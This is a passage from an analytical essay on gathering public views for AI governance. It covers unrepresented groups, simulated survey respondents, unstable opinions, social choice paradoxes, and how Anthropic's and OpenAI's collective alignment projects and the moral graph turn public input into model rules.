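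### People no lottery reaches

Many of the people who never receive an invitation are offline. They can't take part in the Global Dialogues or talk to Anthropic's interviewer, but other surveys can reach them. Afrobarometer, which sends interviewers to people in 39 African countries, scores 0.94 on urban-rural balance when CIP compares it with the population of those countries. Leaving offline people out is harder to justify in a study of visions than in a survey about current products, which might reasonably exclude them because they may have little to say about chatbots. A farmer who has never used a chatbot may still have firm views on who should own the machines in 2050.

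Children are also missing. The Public Record starts at 16, and the Irish jury on AI in health care was open only to adults. The wide support that the Global Dialogues found for AI as an educational tool for children came from adults. A ten-year-old today will be 34 in 2050 and has more at stake in a vision for that year than most of the people organisers have asked. With parents' consent, schools could hold deliberations among pupils. It would be harder to decide how much weight to give the results, since children's views may change a lot before they grow up.

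Future generations are harder to represent. Nobody can select participants who share their traits or opinions, because they don't exist yet and their opinions will partly depend on what people decide now. A society that teaches every child with an AI tutor will probably produce adults who approve of AI tutors. Only the third kind of representation is possible for them. An assembly could, for example, ask a few members to argue on behalf of people living in 2100. Other members could judge whether the arguments were good, but not whether people in 2100 would agree with them.

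### Simulating the missing people

Some researchers propose filling these gaps with language models. In "silicon sampling", a model receives a short description of a person, such as "a woman in her thirties", and answers a questionnaire as that person might. A "digital twin" imitates a particular person, usually using answers the person has already given. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Tessler and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) explores language agents that stand in for individuals when a group decides something. Market researchers already use synthetic data, and *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that Esomar, an industry association, has issued guidance for buyers.

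Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of digital twins in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*. They built each twin from an American's answers to 500 questions, then gave the twins and the real people 19 new studies. The twins were 75% accurate, but random answers would have scored 63%, because the measure gives credit for near misses. On a scale from 1 to 5, a twin that answers 3 when the person answers 4 counts as 75% accurate. Twins built only from a person's demographic details were about as accurate.

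The correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers was about 0.2, so the twins' answers were a poor guide to who would answer higher or lower than others. Their average answers were also off. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking the twins a question reveals the population's average about as accurately as asking ten real people. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's on 94% of the questions.

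Studies with other models and more recent data are somewhat more encouraging. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) tried many ways of building twins from a long-running German household survey. The best version reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59, though picking the best of many versions inflates the result. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel and asked models to predict its members' later answers. On questions about stable subjects such as religion and politics, the best version chose the exact answer 54% of the time, compared with 48% for a model that had no information about the person. The models did best on questions that most people answer alike, and worst on rare or varied answers.

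Simulated participants can also match a population's totals while leaving out some of its people. Suppose half of a population uses AI every day and half wants to pause its development. A model could reproduce both figures without simulating a single daily user who wants a pause. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for such omissions by comparing real and simulated people's complete sets of 100 answers. With all six models, the real people who were hardest to match were further from the nearest simulated person than such people normally are from the nearest other real person. In the main tests, the models did worse than a simple program that drew each answer separately from the real totals, though the program had the advantage of knowing those totals. Stronger models and more reasoning narrowed the gap, so newer models may do better.

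Simulation often seems to work worst for the people organisers find hardest to recruit. Peng and colleagues found twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. An earlier study of Singapore, cited in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), found simulation more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025), a study of Chile, found no strong evidence of demographic bias but warns of larger errors on minority views. Jia and colleagues didn't find large differences by gender, age or household stage either, but they studied a panel of people who already answer surveys. *Beyond WEIRD*, which compares real and simulated answers to policy questions, notes that most research was not designed to test simulation outside rich Western countries.

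CIP wants to test such claims before anyone relies on them. In CIP's *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, a model receives a group's profile and some of its real answers, then predicts how the group's answers to a new question will be distributed. This design is sensible because it tests whether the model captures disagreement within a group. But the correct answers come from the Global Dialogues, which CIP describes here as "highly representative". The rural people in that data are the few who do paid research online, so a model could predict their answers perfectly and still be wrong about other rural people.

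Better data would solve this only by making the simulation unnecessary. To test whether a model can predict what offline farmers think, researchers have to ask offline farmers, and they can then report the answers directly. A model that passed the test could answer later questions more cheaply, but most tests so far have covered familiar matters such as politics, values and religion. Life after most paid work has gone is much less familiar, and the farmers may not have an opinion about it for the model to predict.

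Simulation has more modest uses. Jia and colleagues recommend it for designing surveys and trying out questions. A model could also suggest objections that an absent group, such as farmers, might raise, and an assembly's members could discuss them. They could judge an objection's merits without knowing how many farmers share it.

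## Whether the answers add up to one coherent vision

Offline farmers may have no opinion about life after paid work, but the same may be true of most people who use a chatbot every day. If so, researchers would find no public vision even with a perfectly representative sample. People who do have opinions may hold some that conflict with each other. Even if each person's opinions were consistent, the majority views on separate questions could still contradict one another.

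### Opinions that appear when someone asks

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse examined a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, and 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. You would expect this result if 6 of the 20 had settled opinions and the other 14 flipped a coin each time, since about 7 of those 14 would repeat their answer by luck.

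People may also change their answers because they have changed their minds, so Converse looked at the pattern of changes. If opinions had been drifting, people's answers in the second interview should have predicted their answers in the third better than their first answers did, but both predicted equally well. Converse concluded that on most issues a core of people never changed their opinions and most of the others answered at random, giving what political scientists call "non-attitudes". This explanation best fit a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, on which he thought fewer than 20% had real opinions. It fit other questions less well, probably because some people had changed their minds.

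Answers were more stable on subjects close to people's lives, such as jobs, than on the details of foreign policy. They were also more stable among people who had raised an issue unprompted. This suggests that a question about who should own the machines in 2050 is unlikely to get stable answers, and that the minority who raised society's future in the magic-wand interviews are the most likely to give them.

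Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain the instability differently. They assume that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind first. Someone who hears "guaranteed income" may think of freedom on Monday and of idle neighbours on Thursday. This also explains why small changes to a questionnaire can change the results, because different wording brings different ideas to mind. Zaller later criticised his own book on public opinion for overlooking attitudes that are hard to shape and that citizens may be unable to put into words in a survey. A person with no stable answer about guaranteed incomes might therefore still have a firm sense of what she would find degrading.

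Some evidence suggests that opinions on AI are firmer than this. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a 2026 report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, concludes that the British public "has already made up its mind on AI". Diffusion asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity in six policy areas, and found largely protective views that were similar across demographic groups. Random answers would have split evenly, so the lopsided results count against Converse's explanation. They count less against Zaller and Feldman's, since the same worry may have come to most people's minds when they were asked. Diffusion would need to question the same people again to show that individuals had made up their minds. Its questions were also about present policy rather than the future.

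Fishkin answers such doubts by arguing that deliberation can give people an opinion worth having even if they had none before. *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?* (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that supports this view. After Tanzania discovered natural gas, the researchers surveyed a national sample of 2,001 people about what to do with the money. They brought nearly 400 of them to Dar es Salaam for two days of discussion, and gave another group information without the discussion. The participants who deliberated became less favourable to fuel subsidies and more favourable to oversight of the revenue. The group given only information learned more about gas, but the researchers found none of these changes in its opinions. People seem to have needed the discussion to work out what the facts meant for them.

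If deliberation forms opinions, though, different groups might form different ones. A group's considered opinion can be called the public's only if other groups, hearing the arguments from other experts, would reach roughly the same opinion.

### Public services or cash

Some answers in the eighth Global Dialogue seem to conflict. The Collective Intelligence Project asked participants what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs. Free public services, such as health care, education, transport and housing, came first with 57%, and direct cash came last with 10%. But when it asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

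For their community, 57% of participants chose services, while 67% chose cash from the fund. These shares add up to 124%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 24% and at most 57% made both choices. Only 10% chose cash for their community, so at least 57% chose cash from the fund but something else, whether services or another option, for their community.

The project suspects that people want public services but don't trust public institutions to deliver them. In the same dialogue, 56% of participants distrusted their government to do what is right and 27% trusted it. Distrust can't be the whole explanation, because even if all of the 56% chose cash from the fund, another 11% of participants chose it without distrusting their government. The project publishes its data, so anyone can check whether people who distrusted their government were more likely to choose cash.

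The Center for Global Development's *The Political Paradox of Cash Transfers* made that comparison for gas revenue in Tanzania and found no support for the distrust explanation. People who trusted the government more were slightly more favourable to cash, though the link could be due to chance. During deliberation, participants asked who would account for the payments. That question is worth putting to the Global Dialogue's participants too, because whoever runs a cash programme could steal from it. Some Tanzanians also argued that shared services give citizens a common reason to hold officials to account, whereas cash turns their attention to private interests.

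Question wording had a large effect in Tanzania. When interviewers asked about cash payments alone, 62% were in favour. When they asked people to choose between cash and government spending, far fewer chose cash, and deliberation lowered the share further.

| Group | Preferred cash | Preferred government spending |
|---|---|---|
| Neither information nor deliberation | 28% | 66% |
| Information only | 24% | 69% |
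| Information and deliberation | 18% | 77% |

The 62% and the 28% are compatible, because a person can like cash but prefer clinics. The fall after deliberation is also hard to blame on the organisers, since the centre's own article describes cash transfers as very effective. The Center for Global Development found that wording had a similar effect on answers about fuel. A strong majority wanted the gas used to make fuel and electricity cheaper, until the question included the possibility of selling the gas and spending the revenue on something else.

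That effect doesn't explain the Global Dialogue, where both questions offered services and cash as alternatives. More likely, participants answered differently because one question was about what a community needs and the other was about what a distant fund should do. A person could consistently want her own country to provide free hospitals and a global fund to send money, because a global fund is badly placed to run a hospital in her town. Unsettled opinions may still have contributed. Converse thought people can sincerely hold two inconsistent opinions because they don't see that both concern the same subject, and probably few participants had ever compared ways of spending a global AI fund.

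The project could distinguish between these explanations by offering everyone the same options, but telling a random half that their own government would deliver the help and the other half that a global fund would. If the answers differed, that would show that the provider matters. Repeating the question a month later would show how many people had a settled preference. Until then, the safest reading is that people want both services and cash, from different sources. That is compatible with a single vision, but leaves open how much of the money should go to each.

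### Three consistent voters

Suppose every citizen has resolved such conflicts. Amal, Ben and Clara vote on three questions about their country's future, and all accept that automating most work and guaranteeing everyone an income would together require higher taxes.

| | Automate most work? | Guarantee incomes? | Raise taxes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
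| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each voter's views are consistent. Ben wants automation without the guarantee, and Clara wants the guarantee in a society where most people still work, so neither sees a need for higher taxes. But the three majorities together describe a society that all three voters consider impossible. Most surveys on AI report their results one question at a time. A journalist who read that most people wanted automation and most wanted guaranteed incomes might write that the public wants both, although in this example only Amal does.

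List and Pettit (2002) call this pattern the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. Most judges may find that a contract was valid, and most may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only a minority accept both and hold the defendant liable. In a more extreme case, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they can bear the loss. But none accepts all three points, so they unanimously oppose the purchase even though a majority accepts each reason for it.

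### What Condorcet, Arrow, and List and Pettit proved

The French mathematician Condorcet described a related problem in the 18th century, which arises when people rank whole options instead of answering connected questions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. The table uses the paper's numbers but replaces its abstract options with three futures: guaranteed jobs, a guaranteed income, and a slowdown of AI that preserves most of today's work.

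| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Jobs | Income | Slowdown |
| 4 | Jobs | Slowdown | Income |
| 9 | Income | Slowdown | Jobs |
| 4 | Slowdown | Jobs | Income |
| 2 | Slowdown | Income | Jobs |

Jobs beat income by 12 to 11, income beats the slowdown by 13 to 10, and the slowdown beats jobs by 15 to 8. Whichever future the country adopts, a majority would prefer another. The winner then depends on the voting rule:

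- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, which is the slowdown, and transfers its votes. Jobs win.
- The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second. The slowdown wins with 25 points, ahead of income with 24 and jobs with 20.
- Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority in the cycle, the one for jobs over income. Income wins.

Condorcet showed that such cycles can happen, not that they are common. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, for example, voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban and either one to no regulation, so there was no cycle.

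In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule can't remove the difficulty entirely. He wanted a method that turns any set of individual rankings into a collective ranking without cycles, and he set two further conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must agree, and the collective order of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all these conditions. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual response is to give up the last condition. Whether the public ranks guaranteed jobs above a guaranteed income can then depend on which other societies are on the list.

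List and Pettit's theorem is about procedures for combining people's yes-or-no judgments on connected claims. The procedures it covers accept any combination of individually consistent views, give every person equal weight, and decide every claim by the same rule, based only on who accepts that claim. List and Pettit proved that no such procedure can guarantee a collective position that is complete, free of contradiction, and inclusive of everything that follows logically from it. The problem can arise with only two claims and their combination. Two of the three voters above accept automation and two accept the guarantee, but only one accepts both. In a companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, List and Pettit explain that their theorem and Arrow's are related but that neither follows trivially from the other.

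Each theorem proves that no procedure of a certain kind will produce a coherent collective view in every possible case. The public may still have a common vision, and simple majority voting may work well in many actual cases. List and Pettit's result is more relevant to visions, because a vision usually combines interdependent claims about work, income, ownership and government.

### Ways to get a coherent answer

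Organisers could have people vote on packages, each describing a complete, internally consistent society. This prevents an impossible result but doesn't create agreement. If Amal, Ben and Clara each vote for their favourite package, the result is a three-way tie, and if they rank the packages, cycles can return. There may also be too many packages to consider, since ten yes-or-no features allow up to 1,024 combinations.

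Whoever drafts the packages can also influence the result by accident. Conitzer and colleagues describe diners who prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52% to 48%. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options, its vote splits and the Indian restaurant can win. In the Global Dialogue, 52% chose the jobs society and 39% the income society. If the organisers had offered two jobs societies that differed only slightly in working hours, each might have got 26%, and the income society would have come first. Ranked voting with instant runoff would prevent this, because when one version was eliminated, its votes would go to the other.

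Alternatively, a group can decide which questions are basic and let the answers to the others follow. If the three voters treat automation and the guarantee as basic, taxes must rise, which is Amal's position. If they treat automation and taxes as basic, they have to drop the guarantee, as Ben wants. If they treat the guarantee and taxes as basic, they have to drop automation, as Clara wants. Whoever picks the basic questions therefore decides whose position the group adopts. List and Pettit acknowledge that people often disagree about which questions should come first.

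Contradictions also disappear if the required majority is large enough. With three questions, it has to be more than two-thirds on each, and the majorities in the example are exactly two-thirds. With ten questions, it has to be more than 90%. At least one person must then hold all ten collective views, and if that person is consistent, so are the views. Questions on which no answer reaches the required majority are left without a collective view.

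Deliberation can help even if people still disagree on the answers, as long as they agree on what the dispute is about. List and Pettit call views "unidimensionally aligned" when people can stand in a line so that, on every question, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of people, the majority's views are then those of the person in the middle, so they are as consistent as that person's. Amal, Ben and Clara can't form such a line. But suppose discussion convinces Clara that income guarantees are unaffordable without automation, and she ends up rejecting all three proposals. The three can now line up from the most change to the least, and the majority shares Ben's coherent position, which is to accept automation but reject the guarantee and new taxes.

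It is uncertain how often deliberation has this effect. List and Pettit cite doubts that it brings people closer together. In Tanzania, men and women had nearly identical views on cash before deliberating, but afterwards 21% of women and 14% of men preferred it to government services. People's views can move further apart and still fall along a single line, so the earlier finding that some groups end up further apart doesn't settle whether deliberation aligns them. Organisers of polls on AI could measure alignment directly by comparing each participant's full set of answers before and after. Alignment could also be a bad sign if people like Clara, who wanted security and ordinary work, gave up their position only because the discussion had no place for it.

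### Several visions instead of one

Conitzer and colleagues wrote mainly about training AI models, not choosing a society. They point out that developers who train a model on many people's judgments already combine conflicting preferences, often by a method nobody deliberately chose. They argue that developers should choose the method openly, with help from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions.

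Later work has mostly built on this proposal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) takes the main lesson to be that disagreement is irreducible, so developers should look for a principled way to combine preferences rather than search for one "true" preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, agrees that social choice theory exposes failures in current methods, but cautions that the classical theory alone misses distinctive features of AI training.

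*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) replaces rankings with estimates of how much each person gains or loses. A developer can then maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. The paper illustrates this with people's preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to such estimates, because it covers only rankings, but somebody has to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The method also assumes that each feature of an outcome adds a fixed amount to a person's welfare, which is a poor fit for visions of society. Clara values a guaranteed income where most people work but may dislike it where nobody does. To account for this, the developer would have to treat every important combination of features as a separate feature.

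Organisers can also report several visions instead of a single answer. Conitzer and colleagues discuss voting rules that select a small set of options to reflect the range of opinion, which a chatbot might present as a list. Similarly, a report on public visions could describe each main vision in full, including its costs, and state how many people preferred it and how many more could live with it. This avoids the contradictions of question-by-question majorities, because actual people hold each vision in the report.

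Acting on several visions is harder. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to diners splitting up and going to different restaurants, and concede that it isn't always possible. A national government may need one system for everybody, and separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. Countries could choose differently between guaranteed jobs and guaranteed incomes, but they can't choose separately whether the world contains superintelligence.

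People with different visions may still agree about what each would cost. Amal, Ben and Clara each want a different society, but all three would reject a politician's promise to deliver automation and guaranteed incomes without raising taxes.

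## Turning public input into the behaviour of AI models

A company can act on public input about a chatbot before people agree on what kind of society they want. It only needs to know how they want the chatbot to answer, and can then train it to answer that way. The projects that have tried this asked about a present policy, the rules a developer sets for its models. Because the researchers published the steps they took, we can trace people's words almost all the way from the questionnaire to the finished system.

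### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic was training Claude with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written list of principles called a constitution. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two possible responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a preference model, which scores responses, and the chatbot learns to write responses that score well. Anthropic's employees had chosen the principles, drawing on documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that this gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* says the method suited an alignment assembly because the public can read written principles and propose others, and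 the principles steer the model directly.

The two organisations recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region, and asked them to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals in Polis. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that they excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because participants in the pilots had submitted nonsense. They assumed that this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or used it, but that leaves 42% who had not. The screen was also stricter than that figure suggests, since people had to report both discussing generative AI in the past month and reading about it in the past four months, according to Anthropic.

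The researchers supplied 21 statements to show what a rule might look like, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's own constitution. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding any. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic, and 275 remained. The table follows some of these statements.

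| What participants proposed | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | Reworded it as "Choose the response that is most respectful" |
| Three separate statements against racism, sexism and discrimination | Merged them into one principle |
| "The AI should report illegal activity" | Removed it, because the model had no means of reporting anything |
| "AI should be an ordained minister" | Left it out, because few people agreed |
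| AI should put the common good above individual rights; AI should put individual liberty above collective welfare | Left both out, because the two opinion groups disagreed |

Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements by taking those with the highest Polis scores, which reward agreement in every opinion group. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which, with two groups, a statement reaches if about 85% of each group agrees with it. Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, and the researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 as well. They did this because they knew that training worked with a constitution of roughly that length, not because they had decided that 85% was the right level of consensus. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the process as more democratic but calls it a kind of majority rule. The threshold was well above a bare majority,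 but the criticism still has some force, because a minority spread across both groups can be outvoted in each.

Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) reports that the researchers had 75 principles after merging similar statements, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own constitution. Merging kept the constitution short, but an idea that many people had proposed independently counted only once. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice. The principles also had no order of priority. One was to give balanced information reflecting all sides, and another was to choose the response that "least endorses misinformation". These two conflict when one side of a dispute is wrong, and the researchers left the choice between them to the model.

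### How the public's model behaved

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. To see whether these differences mattered, Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The training was difficult. Early versions answered "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses, until the team reduced the weight of the harmlessness training data. Anthropic doubts the team could have done this without close help from the inventors of the training method.

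Huang and colleagues found the two models equally capable. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and language and 85.6% in school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. Paid raters who chatted with the models found them about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly more harmless. The gap was 22 points on the Elo scale, which means raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. Anthropic's 2023 account reported no significant difference in harmlessness, while the later paper reports that the gap is only just significant.

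The clearest difference was in bias. The test describes an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model resolves it with a stereotype, for instance by assuming that the older of two people couldn't work the computer. The public model was less biased in all nine areas tested, including age, race and disability. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility explains the large improvement on disability. Another possible reason for the lower bias is that the public constitution made the model less likely to take sides. It declined more often than the standard model to give political opinions, and the unbiased answer to an ambiguous question is usually that nobody can tell. With only one model of each kind, it's hard to know how much the results would vary if Anthropic repeated the training.

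The reduction in bias doesn't show that the model did what the participants asked, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of that. They offer examples instead. When asked "Was the moon landing faked?", the standard model refused to answer, while the public model explained the evidence. This fits the public's wish for objectivity, although two of the researchers wrote these prompts specifically to bring out differences between the models. Anthropic also trained both models on the same database of prompts, which it now considers a probable mistake. A principle about disability can have little influence if few of the prompts concern disability. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles.

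In March 2024, Anthropic announced that it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January 2026, doesn't appear to draw on a public process. It credits Anthropic's staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, reports that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles towards a document that teaches the model how to think. This makes the 2023 method harder to repeat, because a thousand people can fill a list by voting on single sentences but can't write a long, connected argument that way. They could still vote on its main conclusions, or on how Claude should handle particular cases.

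### OpenAI compares its rules with people's choices

OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team after funding outside experiments in public input, including Konya and colleagues' work on guidelines for AI assistants. The team works on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Some rules in the Model Spec are fixed, such as those against helping to build a bomb, and others are defaults that users can change, such as the tone of an answer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) reported that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some revisions.

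The next round, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), asked people to judge answers instead of writing rules. About 1,000 people who could read English took part, from 19 countries, with a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where values differ, ranking four answers to each prompt and explaining the ranking. A model had written three of the answers to reflect different opinions about the ideal response, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, supplied the fourth.

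Participants never read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared it with their views indirectly. It gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and told it to rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

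OpenAI concludes that the public largely agrees with its Spec, based on nearly 80% agreement between people and a model that ranked answers using the Spec. That figure may partly reflect the model's training. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably affects how it interprets the rules, so it might agree with people even if the Spec were vague or mistaken. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the answers with no Spec, or with one whose rules had been deliberately altered. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original result would be weak evidence that the public agrees with the Spec.

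The team then looked for changes that would narrow the gaps. In one approach, a model searched the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept whatever brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and reasons and drafted changes by hand. The researcher found points that the model had missed, such as people's wish for a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but working by hand becomes impractical with many more participants.

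OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, gives examples:

| Subject | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | OpenAI clarified that its models may write it, whatever the party or politician, unless it exploits people's characteristics to manipulate them | The old wording was less clear |
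| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many participants wanted more of it, but OpenAI did not allow it | Risk of individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Many participants supported it, and OpenAI agreed in principle but deferred it | It needed more research and better safeguards |

In these examples, public input changed the rules immediately only where OpenAI needed to explain a position it already held. This is partly deliberate, as OpenAI separates clarifications from changes of principle and says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that users and developers can't override.

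### From rankings to reasons

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred but not why. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports reasons collected from the same participants. For each prompt, people rated criteria such as "the response should cite evidence" from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

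To score a model's answer, the researchers add up the criteria it satisfies. Each one contributes:

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

They then divide the total by the highest achievable score. A criterion that 16 people rated counts twice as much as an equally strong one rated by a single person. Participants didn't see each other's additions, so each addition has only one rating, and only the criteria that OpenAI supplied could gain extra weight from having many raters.

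In a follow-up with 982 people, some of whom were new, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores better predicted the group's average ranking, putting about three-quarters of pairs in the right order. OpenAI's GPT-5 models satisfied more than half of the criteria in a shorter version, which keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's, and that a higher score isn't always better.

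### The moral graph

Counting votes can also miss what people learn from experience. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that averaging values or looking for common ground selects "the fat middle of wisdom". A parent of three may know something about raising children that most voters don't, but she can't pass it on through a vote. Klingefjord and colleagues propose a moral graph, which records people's values and which of two values people consider wiser in a given situation.

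The process starts with a hard question that someone has put to a chatbot. The trial used three: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone who wanted to know what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used at the US Capitol. GPT-4 interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If someone began with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made in their own lives and what they had paid attention to when making them. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant paid attention to. Two people who value honesty could get different cards, because one may pay attention to the strength of the evidence and the other to how a listener could misunderstand.

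Next, GPT-4 wrote short stories in which a person moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. Here, "wiser" means that the new value makes the old one unnecessary, either by clarifying what mattered about it or by balancing it with other concerns. If most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the graph gained an arrow from the old value to the new. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to arrows from values that have strong support themselves. If people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, D benefits from both judgements.

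The trial involved 500 Americans, matched to the population on age, sex and political affiliation, who took a median of 15 minutes. It produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value was placed fairly. "Informed autonomy", the value expressed most often by women who had faced a decision about abortion, rose to the top as more judgements were added to the graph, but slipped slightly in a simple vote count. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the graph can reveal expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance. This is one example, though, and rests on about 13 of 60 conversations.

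A bigger weakness is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants may have been responding to a well-told story. The researchers concede that the model's biases could affect the results. They could measure this by having GPT-4 also write each story in reverse, with someone giving up the supposedly wiser value for the other one. If people approved of both stories, the arrow would not show which value is wiser.

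The graph can also contain cycles like the one among guaranteed jobs, a guaranteed income and a slowdown of AI. The researchers found one small cycle in the trial and ignored its arrows. They expect cycles on questions where one side can gain only if the other loses, and suggest using separate models or an ordinary vote for these. Many disputes about a future society, such as who should own the machines, are probably of this kind.

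Klingefjord and colleagues are right that some principles in the public constitution are too vague to guide a model. For example, "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" would fit any conversation. Their list of comments that the 2023 process supposedly surfaced as shared values is weaker evidence. It includes "The AI should not give advice" and the statement about historical injustices, both of which Anthropic's team had left out for lack of support.

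The two methods can also lead to different instructions for a chatbot. Under the public constitution, it should give balanced information that reflects all sides. In the moral graph, participants judged it wiser to help users put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. Americans may want balanced information in general but the moral graph's approach for a frightened girl asking about an abortion, and only a method that records the situation can capture this difference. The moral graph has not yet been used to train a model, which the paper leaves to future work.

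### Public answers as a test for models

Public input can also be used to test finished models. Zarinah Agnew, the Collective Intelligence Project's research director, describes the answers from the Global Dialogues as "ground truth for model evaluations". The project first used them to test the predictions of digital twins. It also opened the data to outsiders through its *Global Dialogues Challenge*, which drew more than 500 participants from 30 countries. They made games, films and poems as well as new tests. The overall winner turned the data into a detective game that teaches children why cultures differ over AI.

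A model that accurately predicts what people want may not act on it. It could predict exactly how many people want to discourage children from becoming attached to AI, and still tell a lonely ten-year-old that it is her best friend. To test behaviour, researchers would have to write that conversation and grade the reply, much as OpenAI did with its criteria. They would also have to decide what discouraging attachment requires, for example whether the model should gently mention other friends or refuse to play the role at all. The survey answers can't settle this, so they can fairly be called "ground truth" only as a record of what people said.

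### What a rule for a chatbot leaves out

One of OpenAI's prompts was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" The criteria participants rated most highly were that the chatbot should cite evidence from real trials, give arguments on both sides, discuss the effect on people's willingness to work, and avoid implying that poor people are lazy. People who want a guaranteed income and people who fear it could support all four. The criteria are therefore useful to a developer, but they don't show whether anybody wants to live in a society with a guaranteed income. The eighth Global Dialogue came closer to finding out what kind of society people want, because it made them choose.

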